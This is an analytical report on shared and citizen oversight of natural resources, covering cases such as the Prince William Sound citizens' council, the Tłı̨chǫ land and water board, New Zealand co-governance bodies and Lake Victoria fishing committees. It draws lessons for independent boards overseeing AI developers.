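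| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Comparison communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

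Across the six sites, monitoring reduced the use or degradation of the resource and made people better informed and more satisfied with it. Slough and colleagues describe these effects as modest. The effects on resource use were largest where overuse was most severe. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's willingness to protect the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

In five of the countries, but not in Brazil, at least 80 percent of the communities kept up monitoring in every quarter of the year. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports low uptake despite careful preparation, and notes that groundwater is hard to measure. Purohit adds that the sensors did not work in every community and that the local organisers were less present. An AI model is more like groundwater than a forest, because people can't inspect it by walking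 around.

The Liberian trial shows how information can improve oversight without protecting the resource. *Citizen monitoring promotes informed and inclusive forest governance in Liberia* (Christensen, Hartman and Samii, 2021) found that chiefs in the comparison communities knew far more than other residents about deals with loggers and farming companies. Chiefs' reports of past deals helped predict forest loss in satellite images, but households' reports did not. Only 5 percent of households in these communities took part in managing the forest.

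In the other 60 communities, monitors patrolled the forest three times and reported to public meetings. The programme cost about $1,200 per community. Residents became better informed and had more influence over the rules, and they reported receiving more of the benefits from logging and other outside business. Chiefs said people scrutinised them more closely. This happened even though the chiefs had nominated the monitors, most of whom came from households with a current or former community leader.

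Monitoring did not reduce forest use or deforestation in Liberia. About 30 percent of households wanted more small-scale logging, farming or commercial concessions in the forest, so giving residents more influence did not create strong pressure for conservation. People who oversee AI might likewise use better information to seek a larger share of the profits rather than a safer release.

The trials tested monitoring without giving communities new legal authority over the resource. They can't show what happens when a government shares decision-making with residents, or whether monitoring works better when residents can also veto a plan. In Brazil and Uganda, some monitored communities also received a second measure, such as help with a conservation plan, which makes the effect of monitoring alone harder to isolate there.

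### Tools that helped

The whale dispute is the best argument for independent technical staff. Whaling captains could explain what the census was missing to scientists who worked for their own regional government and had a reason to investigate. The Ruby Range committee, by contrast, relied on biologists employed by a government that was close to the outfitters. A board overseeing an AI developer would need its own engineers, with funding the developer couldn't cut, to judge whether a safety test could have detected a particular danger.

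The right to commission studies lets a board look for evidence that no one else wants to collect. If the Ruby Range committee could have ordered and paid for a White River survey, it would not have had to exclude the area for lack of data. But this right is much less useful if researchers can't get access to what they need to study. Researchers could put microphones under the ice, but an AI developer controls both the model and the computers that run it, and some developers can redact what outside evaluators publish.

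Joint fact-finding, in which the parties agree what to measure and how before anyone collects the data, can prevent some arguments over the form of evidence. The outfitter who found the missing sheep was the only one who recorded his counts by the government's zones. This made his figures easier to compare with the survey, although the two counts still differed in timing and method. Kluane hunters might have produced comparable counts if everyone had agreed on places and dates in advance. For an AI release, the board and the developer could choose the tests, and decide which results would block the release, before either saw any scores.

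A duty to disclose doubts about evidence gives the other side a chance to answer them. But disclosure alone would not have settled the Yukon dispute over past numbers, because the elders could not supply the independent proof the biologists needed. The duty would be more useful if doubters also had to say what evidence would change their minds, and if the board had money to collect it.

Even with all these tools, a board will sometimes have to decide without good data. In Yukon, the lack of proof let the outfitters keep hunting, and in Alaska an uncertain count stopped the whalers from hunting. Indigenous people lost out both times. An AI board would need to settle in advance who loses out when the evidence is uncertain. The developer would have a reason to provide the agreed test results if a release had to wait for them, but could benefit from withholding them if the release could go ahead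 anyway.

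## Can affected residents oversee a company?

The boards described so far mostly share decisions with a government. A board for AI would also have to deal with a private company that owns the technology and profits from it. The nearest equivalent in natural resources is in Alaska, where residents have monitored an oil terminal and its tankers since 1990. The company that runs the terminal pays for this oversight and gives the residents access, but it doesn't have to take their advice.

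### The contract with Alyeska

On 23 March 1989, a committee in the port of Valdez met to discuss how local people could help prevent oil spills. Riki Ott, from the nearby town of Cordova, warned that a spill was only a matter of time. A few hours later, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Hartwell writes in Petroleum News that the oil industry had rejected citizen oversight of the terminal and tankers until then.

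In August 1989 one of Alaska's senators introduced a bill to set up citizen oversight. On 8 February 1990, while Congress was still working on the legislation, a group of residents signed a contract with Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and the Valdez terminal for the oil companies that own them. The group became the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council. Many of its founders were also promoting citizen oversight in Congress, so Alyeska had good reason to expect the law would soon require something similar. Ginsburg, Sterling and Gotteherer, who worked for the council, called it "a national experiment in providing citizens with a voice in corporate decisions".

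Under the contract, Alyeska funds the council every year and gives it access to the company's facilities, much as some AI companies now do for outside evaluators. The original payment was at least $2 million a year, according to the council's *1990 financial statement*. The *Contract between the Council and Alyeska* gives Alyeska no right to "any degree of control over the formation or operation" of the council. It remains in force as long as oil flows through the pipeline, so the company can't end it over a report it dislikes.

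The council has at least 17 staff, and five volunteer committees advise it on technical matters. It hires outside experts and has sampled mussels and sediment for more than 30 years, so it doesn't depend entirely on Alyeska for information about pollution in the area.

### What the Oil Pollution Act added

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, noting in its findings that many people blamed the spill partly on complacency in the industry and among the officials who monitored it. The Act set up two trial programmes of citizen oversight, one for Prince William Sound and one for Cook Inlet, another Alaskan oil region. Congress took the idea from the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland, which it described as the safest in Europe.

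The Act's section on citizen oversight, now in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* title, contains a standard model for these councils. Seats go to local governments and to groups representing commercial fishing, fish farming, Alaska Natives, recreation, tourism and the environment. Government agencies attend but don't vote. The council monitors the terminal and tankers, reviews plans for preventing and cleaning up spills, and can do its own research.

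The council sends its recommendations to a four-member association that represents the terminal's owners, the tankers' owners, the state and the federal government. If the association rejects a recommendation or changes it significantly, it must give written reasons within five days. Federal agencies must also consult the council before taking substantive action on permits and similar matters, except in an emergency. But the programmes are "advisory only", and the organisations the Act creates can sue only over a contract.

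The Act keeps the council funded by making the companies' payments a condition of approval for the spill plans they are required to have.

The Prince William Sound council works under an exception to this model, which lets an existing citizens' group replace the standard council. Alyeska or one of its owners must fund the group by contract for the life of the pipeline, and the president must certify each year that the group serves the Act's aims and broadly represents the area. The president has delegated the certification, which the Coast Guard now carries out.

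The exception gives the council more control over its membership. In the standard model, the governor appoints some of the voting members from lists that interest groups supply. In Prince William Sound, 19 groups, including towns and Native organisations, choose the 20 directors and can replace them at any time.

The council may also lose some procedural rights. While the exception applies, the Act treats the standard requirements as satisfied, including the five-day rule and the agencies' duty to consult. The council has said that agencies must consult it, but the Act's wording makes this uncertain. It is also unclear whether the ban on lawsuits applies to the council, because the ban covers organisations the Act created and the council existed before the Act.

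The council's members keep their own legal rights. In March 2025, the City of Valdez, which has a seat on the council, asked the state for a formal hearing on the terminal's spill plan (Staser, 2025, in *Request for Adjudicatory Hearing*).

The standard model also protects the council's funding indirectly. If Alyeska broke the contract, the exception would no longer apply, and the company would be subject to a standard council and the rule that links its spill plans to that council's funding. It would therefore gain little by refusing to pay.

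The council is at the "consulted" level of the five-level scale. It has better information and more secure funding than most consultative bodies, but neither Alyeska nor a regulator needs its agreement to act.

### What the council achieved

In *Role of Citizen Oversight in the Safe Management of Oil Transportation Operations* (2012), the council said it had led the effort to create the present system of tugs that escort tankers, and had commissioned much of the research. It said its research had also led to vapour controls at the terminal's loading berths, which reduce air pollution. The council also said it had paid for much of the equipment for a radar that detects icebergs, hired a consultant whose recommendations led to a major upgrade of the terminal's fire systems, and helped to fund 327 plans for protecting sensitive places, such as salmon streams, from a spill.

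Some of these claims need qualifying. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, dates the escort system to 1989, before the council had its contract. The council therefore improved an existing system. In 1993, for example, it was working on a major study of how to tow a disabled tanker, to help determine whether the existing procedures were good enough. Tugs escorted all 53 tankers that loaded at Valdez in the first three months of 2026.

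The council also lists its work on the rule requiring double hulls on tankers. But Congress had debated double hulls for years before the spill, according to Lewis's *The Potential Benefits of a Regional Citizens' Advisory Council*.

GAO's *Oil Spill Prevention* (1993), the best independent assessment of the early years, found that the two Alaskan programmes had greatly increased citizens' involvement in environmental oversight and that the councils managed their money properly. But the partnership Congress wanted had not developed. The councils, companies and agencies disagreed about which studies to do, who could review and release the results, and how far the councils should campaign for change.

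According to Maritime Reporter's *Alaska's Oil Spill Prevention Programs* (1993), industry and government officials said the Prince William Sound council's review of spill plans had been invaluable because it passed on the concerns of communities and fishermen. The companies' praise is fairly good evidence that the advice was useful, since they had been arguing with the councils and had little reason to flatter them. But it doesn't show that the advice made a spill less likely. Tankers became safer after 1989 for several reasons, including stricter federal rules, and nobody can say how much of the improvement the council caused.

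### Leaking tanks and damaged liners

Two later disputes show more clearly what the council can and can't do. Early in 2022, after a winter of heavy snow, an Alyeska employee reported smelling fumes at the terminal. Vapour was leaking from 12 of its 14 working oil storage tanks. The council commissioned a safety review and published it in April 2023. The review warned of a "risk of a serious accident or incident in the near future", according to Alaska Public Media's *New Report Details Wide-Ranging Safety Concerns at Valdez Marine Terminal* (2023).

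That month the council also wrote to Congress that the Joint Pipeline Office no longer effectively coordinated the 12 federal and state agencies that oversee the pipeline and terminal. Alaska's two senators asked GAO to investigate.

GAO's *Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (2025) largely supported the council. The agencies had scaled back their joint work since 2005, and some officials and outside groups saw possible gaps in oversight, especially at the terminal. KNBA (2025), an Alaskan radio station, reported that the office had cut back field inspections and published no reports for most of the past 20 years. However, Alyeska's accident rate from 2015 to 2025 was lower than those of half the other operators of long pipelines for oil and similar liquids, and GAO did not find that the pipeline had a poor record.

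By May 2026 the agencies were revising the agreement that sets out their roles and building a new public website, as GAO had recommended. Alyeska had also responded, and two years after the safety review the council said many areas had improved but that it still had concerns, according to a summary published with *GAO report looks at Joint Pipeline Office*.

Progress has been much slower on the liners around the storage tanks. The liners are meant to stop spilled oil from reaching groundwater and then the sea. They are almost 50 years old and lie under three to five feet of gravel, which makes them hard to inspect. The council described the dispute in its *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025).

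| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | Investigations find cracks and holes in the liners |
| 2019 | The council urges the state regulator to make sure the liners would hold spilled oil |
| January 2023 | The council publishes a study of an electrical method that can find damage without digging up the liners |
| July 2024 | Alyeska tries out the electrical method and a similar one |
| February 2025 | The regulator gives Alyeska until July 2026 to begin inspections and until November 2028 to finish |
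| August 2025 | Alyeska abandons the electrical method and proposes to flood the area around the tanks instead |

The council's *Minutes, Annual Board Meeting* (2026) record a discussion of the flood test that May. Lois Epstein, who represents environmental groups on the council, doubted that Alyeska could detect a leak without measuring exactly how much water went in. She asked whether the company would add a tracer, a substance that would show where the water went. An Alyeska vice president said the company had considered a tracer but wasn't pursuing one. Its main worries were how using one would look and whether the company could contain the tracer if a liner leaked.

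So a resident could question a senior manager in public about a technical weakness in a safety test, and get an answer. But the council couldn't require Alyeska to do a better test or restrict operations in the meantime. The terminal loaded nearly 42 million barrels in the first three months of 2026.

The leaking tanks may have brought a faster response because workers could smell the leaks. A damaged liner causes no visible harm until a tank spills. Many AI safeguards are like the liners, because nobody may notice they are inadequate until something else goes wrong.

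### Paying for independence

The council relies heavily on money from Alyeska, the company it watches. In its budget for the 2027 financial year, the council planned to spend about $5.5 million. It expected $4.46 million from Alyeska, which was 98 percent of its expected income, and planned to cover the shortfall with money left over from earlier years. Alyeska's payments have more than doubled since 1990, but inflation probably accounts for most of the increase.

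Such dependence creates a risk of capture. The contract obliges Alyeska to keep paying, but the two sides renegotiate the amount every three years. In 2026 they agreed on funding for another three years. At the same May meeting, the council's president said he and the executive director were working on Alyeska's request for a code of conduct agreement. The council already asks its directors, staff and volunteers to sign its own code each year. Depending on the terms, a code agreed with Alyeska could encourage courtesy or make people reluctant to criticise the company.

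Alyeska does not appear to have captured the council so far. The council has published a warning of a serious accident and asked Congress to examine the regulators, which a captured body would be unlikely to do. Still, the public record can't show whether the council ever decided against a study because it had a negotiation coming up. Company funding isn't unusual in this system, since Alyeska also has to reimburse two of the government agencies that oversee the pipeline.

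The yearly certification may also put pressure on the council. The council needs approval from the Coast Guard, which regulates the tankers and has a non-voting seat on the council, and whose work the council may have to criticise. The Coast Guard also asks in its questionnaire whether the council builds "cooperation rather than confrontation with industry and government". This fits the Act's aims, but it could discourage a council from pressing an unpopular complaint.

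In practice, certification has been routine. All 76 public comments the U.S. Coast Guard received before its 2023 decision supported the council. *Council recertified by Coast Guard*, the council's notice of its 2025 approval, gave February 2026 as the expiry date. A government shutdown delayed the next approval until late June, according to the council's *Council recertified by U.S. Coast Guard*. The council kept working in the meantime, and its new certification runs until 28 February 2027.

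### Cook Inlet and the Ekati diamond mine

The Cook Inlet council has the same advisory role but began with a weaker contract. For Prince William Sound, the Act requires a contract that lasts for the life of the pipeline. For Cook Inlet, it only requires the companies to fund a voluntary group "on an annual basis" and doesn't say for how long. Ten companies at first paid the Cook Inlet council $600,000 a year, less than a third of what Alyeska paid the other council.

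The companies also obtained tighter limits on what the Cook Inlet council could do with their money. In August 1992 the council agreed not to spend industry funds on lobbying until its contract expired at the end of 1994. The Prince William Sound council signed a lobbying agreement the following April, but it could still campaign among the public and urge officials to change regulations. Two councils are too few to prove that secure funding made the difference. But a lobbying ban can matter a great deal to an advisory body. A strict ban might have stopped the Prince William Sound council from sending Congress the letter that led to the GAO review.

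In 2014 Congress changed the standard funding terms for Cook Inlet from a maximum of $1 million a year to a minimum of $1.4 million. The Coast Guard most recently recertified the council for the year ending 31 August 2026 (*Recertification of Cook Inlet Regional Citizens' Advisory Council*, 2025).

A 1997 environmental agreement created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency, a watchdog that oversees the Ekati diamond mine in Canada's Northwest Territories. According to the agency's *2021-22 Highlights at the Ekati Diamond Mine* (2022), Indigenous governments and organisations appoint four of its seven directors. The federal and territorial governments and the mining company jointly appoint the other three, after consulting Indigenous governments. The agency says its directors are independent of whoever appointed them and can't work for the company or a government.

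The agency reviews the company's monitoring and commissions independent experts when it needs them. Its *2020-21 Annual Report* (2021) assesses the government regulators as well as the company. The company has to respond to the agency's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. It is less clear whether Alyeska has to respond to the council in Prince William Sound.

The agency has recently found serious faults in the company's reporting. In *Comments on the 2024 Environmental Agreement Annual Report, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2025), it judged the company's full report satisfactory but not the summary, which left out cases in which the mine had exceeded its water licence limits and said too little about raised levels of mercury and selenium in fish. The following May the agency found another company report unsatisfactory because of gaps in the results on air, water, fish and caribou (*Environmental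 Impact Report 2025, Comments, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2026)). The duty to respond lets the agency put such problems on record, but it evidently hasn't ensured good reporting.

A regulator with formal powers can go further. In April 2024 the Wek'èezhìı Land and Water Board, which regulates land and water use in the area, declined to approve the company's plan for closing the mine and cleaning up the site. According to the board's *Ekati Closure and Reclamation Plan Version 3.1* (2024), the company had to do significant work before it submitted another version. The company itself had recommended against approval, so the board was not overruling it. The board also complained that the plan was hardly more detailed than earlier ones, so even the power to refuse approval had not produced quick progress.

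### Can access, money and publicity replace formal power?

The Prince William Sound council may have influence without formal power because it can see what the company does, pay experts to assess it and tell the public what they find. In *About the Council*, the council also argues that it is relatively free of the pressures on companies, which have to make profits, and on agencies, which politicians may push to favour development. Lewis, a lawyer who has held senior posts in two federal departments, supports such councils but thinks their only "teeth" are appeals to local public opinion.

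The liners are a good test of this explanation. The council had access, steady funding and a public platform throughout. It identified a specific problem, paid for research into a solution and kept raising the matter. Yet the regulator's deadline for finishing the inspections is nine years after the council's first recommendation. If access, funding and a platform could replace formal power, the company should have settled the matter much sooner.

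In the dispute over the leaking tanks, the council achieved more by persuading others to use their powers. Its report put pressure on Alyeska, and its letter led two senators to bring in Congress's auditors, who could question a dozen agencies. The council had the access and money to find out what was wrong, and publicity gave people with authority a reason to act. This kind of influence depends on somebody else having the power to require changes and being willing to use it.

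The council seems to recognise this. It has lobbied to protect the budget of Alaska's spill prevention office, and its state lobbyist said the council needed a "functioning entity" to deal with. At the May 2026 meeting, an official from the federal Bureau of Land Management described staff losses that had pushed work onto other offices. The council's president said that the political climate had changed the oversight agencies' tone and that their budgets and workforces had shrunk. A citizens' council could partly make up for a weak regulator by finding problems the regulator had missed, but it couldn't order anyone to fix them.

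Some of the council's early successes might be evidence that a company will make expensive changes without a legal order, but the council's own list doesn't separate the changes Alyeska made voluntarily from those that regulators required or were about to require. The council also paid for much of the iceberg radar equipment itself, so it didn't have to persuade the company to bear the whole cost.

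### No power to stop, and few chances to start

The lack of a veto may be tolerable at an oil terminal because tankers load there every few days, so good advice that comes too late for one voyage can still make later ones safer. The same would be true of some AI oversight, such as advice on how a developer tests its models. But a council that can only advise would be little use against an irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

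Another objection is that companies accept such oversight only after a disaster. The history of Prince William Sound supports this, because residents were asking for a role before the spill and got one only afterwards. In 1990 Congress expected similar programmes to follow at other major oil terminals. But even a disaster is not always enough. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, some members of Congress proposed a citizens' council for the Gulf Coast, and a committee approved the bill, but it went no further. Lewis argued for a Gulf council again in April 2026, and hoped that Congress would reconsider it if there was another major spill.

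Ekati is an exception. The agreement that created its monitoring agency came a year before the mine opened, and no disaster there had forced the company to accept it. A company needs government permission to open a mine, so governments can demand independent oversight in return. An AI developer would face similar pressure only if it needed permission for something, such as building a data centre or releasing a model.

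## What makes shared arrangements last?

In 2014 Canada's Parliament voted to merge the Wek'èezhìı Land and Water Board into a larger board. The Tłı̨chǫ, the Indigenous people whose treaty had created the Wek'èezhìı board, went to court before the merger took effect. The board survived, and in 2024 it declined to approve the Ekati mine's closure plan. Governments in New Zealand and Uganda have also acted against shared arrangements, some of which ended within months.

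### The Mackenzie Valley merger

The Mackenzie Valley Resource Management Act, a 1998 federal law, governs land and water in much of the Northwest Territories. Three regional boards issue permits and water licences in the Gwich'in, Sahtu and Tłı̨chǫ treaty areas, and a fourth board covers the rest of the valley and projects that cross boundaries. The 2014 law would have replaced all four with a single board. One aim was to bring northern regulation into line with the rest of Canada, according to *Bill C-88* (Banks, 2019), a summary written for members of Parliament.

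The government had some warning that this could be a problem. The Supreme Court of the Northwest Territories' *Reasons for Judgment* (2015) describes a government-commissioned review from 2008 that set out two options. One was to abolish the regional boards, which would require all parties to agree to amend the treaties. The other was a smaller reform that kept the boards. Officials met the Tłı̨chǫ Government several times between 2010 and 2012, and although it objected throughout, Parliament passed the merger.

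The Tłı̨chǫ Government appointed two of the regional board's four members, not counting the chair. On the merged board it would have appointed one of ten. Panels of three would have handled regional applications, and the chair would have had to include the Tłı̨chǫ appointee only "if it is reasonable to do so". The Tłı̨chǫ Government sued in May 2014. The table lists the provisions that mattered most.

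| Provision | What it does | Role in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution Act 1982, section 35 | Protects treaty rights | Allowed a court to hold up an Act of Parliament |
| Tłı̨chǫ Agreement, 22.3.2 | Says that a board for the area "shall be established" | Main basis for the claim that Canada couldn't abolish the board |
| Tłı̨chǫ Agreement, 22.3.3(b) | Lets the Tłı̨chǫ Government appoint half the members, apart from the chair | Gave the Tłı̨chǫ the share of power they stood to lose |
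| Tłı̨chǫ Agreement, 22.4.1 | Lets a board for a larger area take over the regional board's powers, without the half-share rule | Canada's main defence |
| Tłı̨chǫ Agreement, 1.1.1 | Defines consultation to include "full and fair consideration" of the other side's views | Second ground for the lawsuit |
| Devolution Act 2014, section 253(2) | Lets the cabinet choose when the merger takes effect | The court suspended this power |

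On 27 February 2015 the court granted an injunction that stopped the merger until a trial could decide whether it was lawful. The new board had been due to start work on 1 April, according to Infotel (2015). To get the injunction, the Tłı̨chǫ Government had to show that there was a serious question to try, that waiting for the trial without an injunction would cause it irreparable harm, and that this harm outweighed the harm an injunction would cause to Canada and the public.

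The judge thought Canada's reading of 22.4.1 was "far from a foregone conclusion", because the clause might only allow a larger board alongside the regional one. If the merger went ahead, experienced staff might leave, and the Tłı̨chǫ could never get back their part in decisions made in the meantime. An injunction would only delay Canada if it won at trial. The timing also favoured an injunction, because the merger had not begun and a working system would stay in place.

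The board's performance did not decide the case. The Tłı̨chǫ Government (2015) called the regional boards "successful and long-standing", but the judge found no evidence that they served the public better than a larger board would. The judge added that deciding this would mean ruling on whether Canada was governing well, which was not a court's job.

Canada appealed, according to the Tłı̨chǫ Government's *NWT Supreme Court Judgment on the Interlocutory Injunction*. But a Tłı̨chǫ lawyer told Infotel that no trial could take place before the federal election expected that autumn. The governing party lost, and its successor began consultations in September 2016. A minister later told a parliamentary committee that the merger had violated constitutionally protected agreements, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The repeal became law on 21 June 2019, according to the Government of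 Canada's *Legislation advancing responsible co-management of natural resources in North receives Royal Assent* (2019).

No trial court decided whether the merger broke the treaty. The constitution gave the Tłı̨chǫ enough time for a friendlier government to take office, but the previous government might have won the case if it had been re-elected.

### Two kinds of body in New Zealand

New Zealand's Parliament can repeal almost any law by a simple majority, and no court can strike down its Acts. The country's shared bodies therefore lack the protection that treaties give such bodies in Canada. Even so, some have proved much harder to abolish than others.

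New Zealand's shared arrangements differ in how they began. In 1840 the British Crown and many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In recent decades governments have negotiated settlements with individual tribes over past breaches of the treaty, and Parliament has passed each settlement into law. Several settlements created shared bodies for rivers or land. Other shared arrangements came from ordinary government policy.

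| Arrangement | Origin | How it shared power | After the 2023 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waikato River Authority | Settlement, 2010 | River tribes and the Crown each appoint five of ten members | Kept |
| Te Urewera, a former national park | Settlement, 2014 | The Tūhoe people and the Crown appoint the board | Kept |
| Te Awa Tupua, the Whanganui River | Settlement, 2017 | The river is a legal person, and the tribes and the Crown each nominate one of the two people who act for it | Kept |
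| Oversight of regional water services | Policy, 2022 | Councils and local tribes would hold equal numbers of seats | Repealed in February 2024 |
| Māori Health Authority | Policy, 2022 | A separate agency helped to plan and pay for health services for Māori | Abolished in 2024 |

A coalition of the National, Act and New Zealand First parties took office in November 2023. Within about three months, Parliament had voted to end both policy arrangements. Opponents of abolishing the health authority had secured an urgent hearing at the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates alleged breaches of the Treaty. By introducing its bill two days before the hearing, the government ended the tribunal's power to examine the plan. In Canada, by contrast, the delay between passing the merger and starting it had given a court time to act.

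A settlement is hard to undo because the tribe gave up its historical claims in return. A government that abolished a river authority would reopen a dispute the Crown had promised was closed. The water and health bodies were not part of any such bargain.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legal form, though. The abolished bodies dealt with expensive national services, and the coalition parties had campaigned against them. Many councils also disliked the water reforms because they didn't want to lose control of their pipes and treatment plants. The settlement bodies affect fewer people, so politicians may have had less reason to abolish them.

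### The river plan and the 2026 election

A shared body can also survive while a government delays the work that body was meant to bring about. The Waikato settlement includes Te Ture Whaimana, a legal vision for restoring the river. To help carry it out, the regional council drew up Plan Change 1, a set of rules on farm pollution, as the first step in an 80-year programme. *14 Years of Work Put on Ice* (Tukaki, 2026) describes the long negotiations between tribes, farmers, councils, industry and environmental groups that produced the rules.

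In 2025 the government stopped most council plan changes but exempted those that Treaty settlements required, according to Scoop's *Government To Stop Council Plan Changes*. The Environment Court largely upheld the Waikato rules in 2026, but that August the government paused key parts of them until 2032.

Ministers said the rules were "complex, costly, and duplicative" and would take effect just as a new planning system replaced the law behind them, according to the National Party's *Certainty for Waikato and Manawatū-Whanganui farmers* (2026). The timing was a reasonable concern, since farmers might have had to comply with two systems in quick succession. But six years is a long pause, and it gave a well-organised lobby what it had asked for. Federated Farmers called the decision "a direct response to the concerns we've been raising", as quoted in Rural News Group's *Federated Farmers Welcomes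 Pause on Waikato PC1 Rules* (2026).

The chair of Waikato-Tainui, the largest of the river tribes, said the delay undermined the settlement (*Waikato-Tainui's Visionless Govt Dismissed Rule of Law Again*, 2026). A Māori member of Parliament went too far in arguing that the vision "can override other pieces of legislation" (Te Ao Māori News, *Hana-Rāwhiti Maipi-Clarke calls on govt to honour Waikato and Waipā awa commitments*, 2026). The vision outranks national policy statements and council plans, but Parliament can override it with a later Act.

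The pause did not repeal anything in the settlement. Waikato Regional Council said in *Council responds to Government's RMA announcement* that the vision was as significant as before and that many farmers had already changed their practices. But national reform had been slowing shared work for months. In May, a presentation to the region's *Waiora Co-Governance Committee* (2026) recommended that it stop developing freshwater policy until the new national rules were clear.

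The three coalition parties won 65 of the 130 seats in the November 2026 election and need the support of Opportunity, a centrist party with seven seats (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Talks were still going on at the start of December, and Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government was unlikely before the new year.

One dispute in the coalition talks is over the Waitangi Tribunal, which Act campaigned to wind up and Opportunity insists on leaving alone (Chapman, 2026, *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*). Closing the tribunal wouldn't abolish the river bodies, but Māori would lose one of the places where they can challenge attempts to weaken those bodies.

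### Soldiers on Lake Victoria

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda share Lake Victoria, and all three organised the lake's fishing communities into beach management units. Boat owners, crew, fish traders and processors registered with the unit at their landing site and elected its committee. The committees recorded catches, helped decide who got a licence, and joined patrols against illegal nets.

Uganda gave its units legal status through fisheries rules issued in 2003, but this gave them little protection. In November 2015, three months before a presidential election, President Yoweri Museveni suspended the units, citing corruption and the harassment of fishers. The suspension was probably popular with many voters, because the units helped enforce rules that cost fishers money.

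The complaints had some basis, as researchers had found committee members around the lake taking bribes to ignore illegal fishing, often alongside police and fisheries officers. Corruption that widespread was a reason to reform the whole enforcement system, but the suspension removed the only part of it that fishers elected.

In 2017 the army took over enforcement on Uganda's side of the lake. Soldiers destroyed illegal boats and nets, and fishers accused them of beatings and killings. Fish processors credited the army with a recovery in exports of Nile perch, the lake's most valuable catch. The recovery is weak evidence that soldiers manage a fishery better than committees do, because the army had far more money, boats and force than the units had. Exports are also a poor measure of how people who fish for local markets fared, and many of them lost their boats.

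### When donors leave

Foreign aid paid for much of the early training and organisation of the Lake Victoria units, as it did for many co-management schemes in Africa. Such schemes may end when the grant does, but the evidence for this is limited, partly because researchers often study a scheme while its project is running. None of the arrangements that Whitehouse and Fowler reviewed had lasted more than about ten years, so their review can't show how many outlive their funding.

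A forest project in Haiti shows why it can be hard to identify what made a shared arrangement fail. From 1996, the World Bank and the Haitian government tried to set up co-management in the country's last forests. International sanctions interrupted the project in 2001, but IIED's *Natural Resource Policy and Instruments* gives three other reasons why it had failed to produce workable agreements: the state couldn't protect local groups from violence and corruption, people didn't trust officials, and agencies wouldn't hand over formal authority. More money might have kept the meetings going without solving these problems.

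Donor money can also hide a lack of domestic support. A ministry may accept a committee because a grant depends on it, then have no reason to keep it once the grant ends. IIED notes that outside influence over a country's policies can leave it unclear whose policies they are.

A permanent fund is one way to avoid relying on short grants. According to IIED's *Learning by Doing in Co-management Institutions*, Australia set up a reserve fund in 1997 for environmental work, some of it run by communities. The fund's A$1.1 billion came from the partial sale of a telephone company. The Waikato River Authority manages a clean-up fund that the Crown agreed to pay into over about 30 years. Such a fund protects a body from yearly budget cuts, but not from a legislature that decides to abolish it.

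### Law, money, allies and results

The evidence is clearest for legal entrenchment. The Tłı̨chǫ board, which had constitutional protection, survived a hostile Act of Parliament. New Zealand's settlement bodies survived a hostile political climate with weaker protection, though a government could still delay the river rules. The bodies based only on policy or ministerial rules ended quickly. A board that an AI developer created through its own policy would be similarly vulnerable, as are the safety commitments that AI companies can revoke.

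Entrenchment needs someone to enforce it. The Tłı̨chǫ Government could do so because it has its own lawyers and law-making powers. An organisation representing the Sahtu had also sued. Individual hunters would have struggled to bring the case. But being organised was not enough. The Māori Health Authority's determined supporters lost because they had no legal means of stopping the repeal. In Waikato, both sides were organised, and the farmers had influence with the government.

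Secure funding seems to affect whether a board can do its job more than whether it survives. The best example of such funding is the Alaskan council's contract, which requires the oil company to pay for as long as the pipeline runs. Guaranteed funding would not have saved the Māori Health Authority, whose opponents controlled Parliament.

Of the possible reasons shared arrangements last, visible usefulness has the least support. The Canadian judge disregarded it, and Parliament abolished the New Zealand water bodies before they had started work, so they could not show whether they were useful. Even centuries of good results may not be enough to protect an arrangement. The Borana herders of Ethiopia had long managed their pastures and wells through customary rules, and IIED credits them with conserving a rich variety of wildlife. But the law did not recognise common property, so local officials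 treated the land as ownerless and gave much of it away.

A bad reputation can still make a body easier to remove, as in Uganda. IIED argues that successful local experiments have sometimes persuaded governments to change the law in their favour. If so, being useful may help a board gain legal protection, which matters more than usefulness when somebody tries to end the board. This evidence comes from a handful of well-known disputes, though, and would miss boards that ended quietly.

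The timing of a change may matter as much as the strength of the law. The Tłı̨chǫ had just over a year between the passage of the merger law and the merger's planned start. If an AI developer had to give a year's notice before ending or weakening an oversight board, and the board kept its powers in the meantime, the board's supporters would have time to go to court or find political allies.

### Entrenchment and review

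The main argument against entrenchment is that it protects bad boards as well as good ones. The injunction would have saved the Tłı̨chǫ board even if the board had been incompetent, since the judge did not assess its work. If Uganda's constitution had protected the beach units, corrupt committee members would have been harder to remove. Congress was able to make scientific advice binding on the US fishery councils in 2006 because an ordinary statute governed them. If the fishing industry had held a constitutional right to set catch limits, the reform might have been impossible.

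This objection is even stronger for AI because the technology changes so fast. A board designed around one generation of models might be asking the wrong questions within a few years, and a developer or a captured board could use its entrenched position to block improvements.

The usual way to let a lasting arrangement change is a review clause, which requires someone to examine the arrangement at fixed intervals and sets out how the parties can change it. The Mackenzie Valley law has a similar provision. At least every five years, an independent auditor must examine the state of the environment and how well regulation protects it. The auditor can recommend changes but can't abolish a board.

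It is difficult to decide what should happen if the parties disagree after a review. If the board expires unless everyone renews it, the stronger party can simply wait for it to end, but if it continues unless everyone agrees to change it, the allies of a captured board can block reform indefinitely. One compromise is to make some features harder to change than others. For example, affected groups could have a guaranteed share of the seats that can't be reduced without their consent, while an ordinary majority could change the board's procedures, staff and technical standards.

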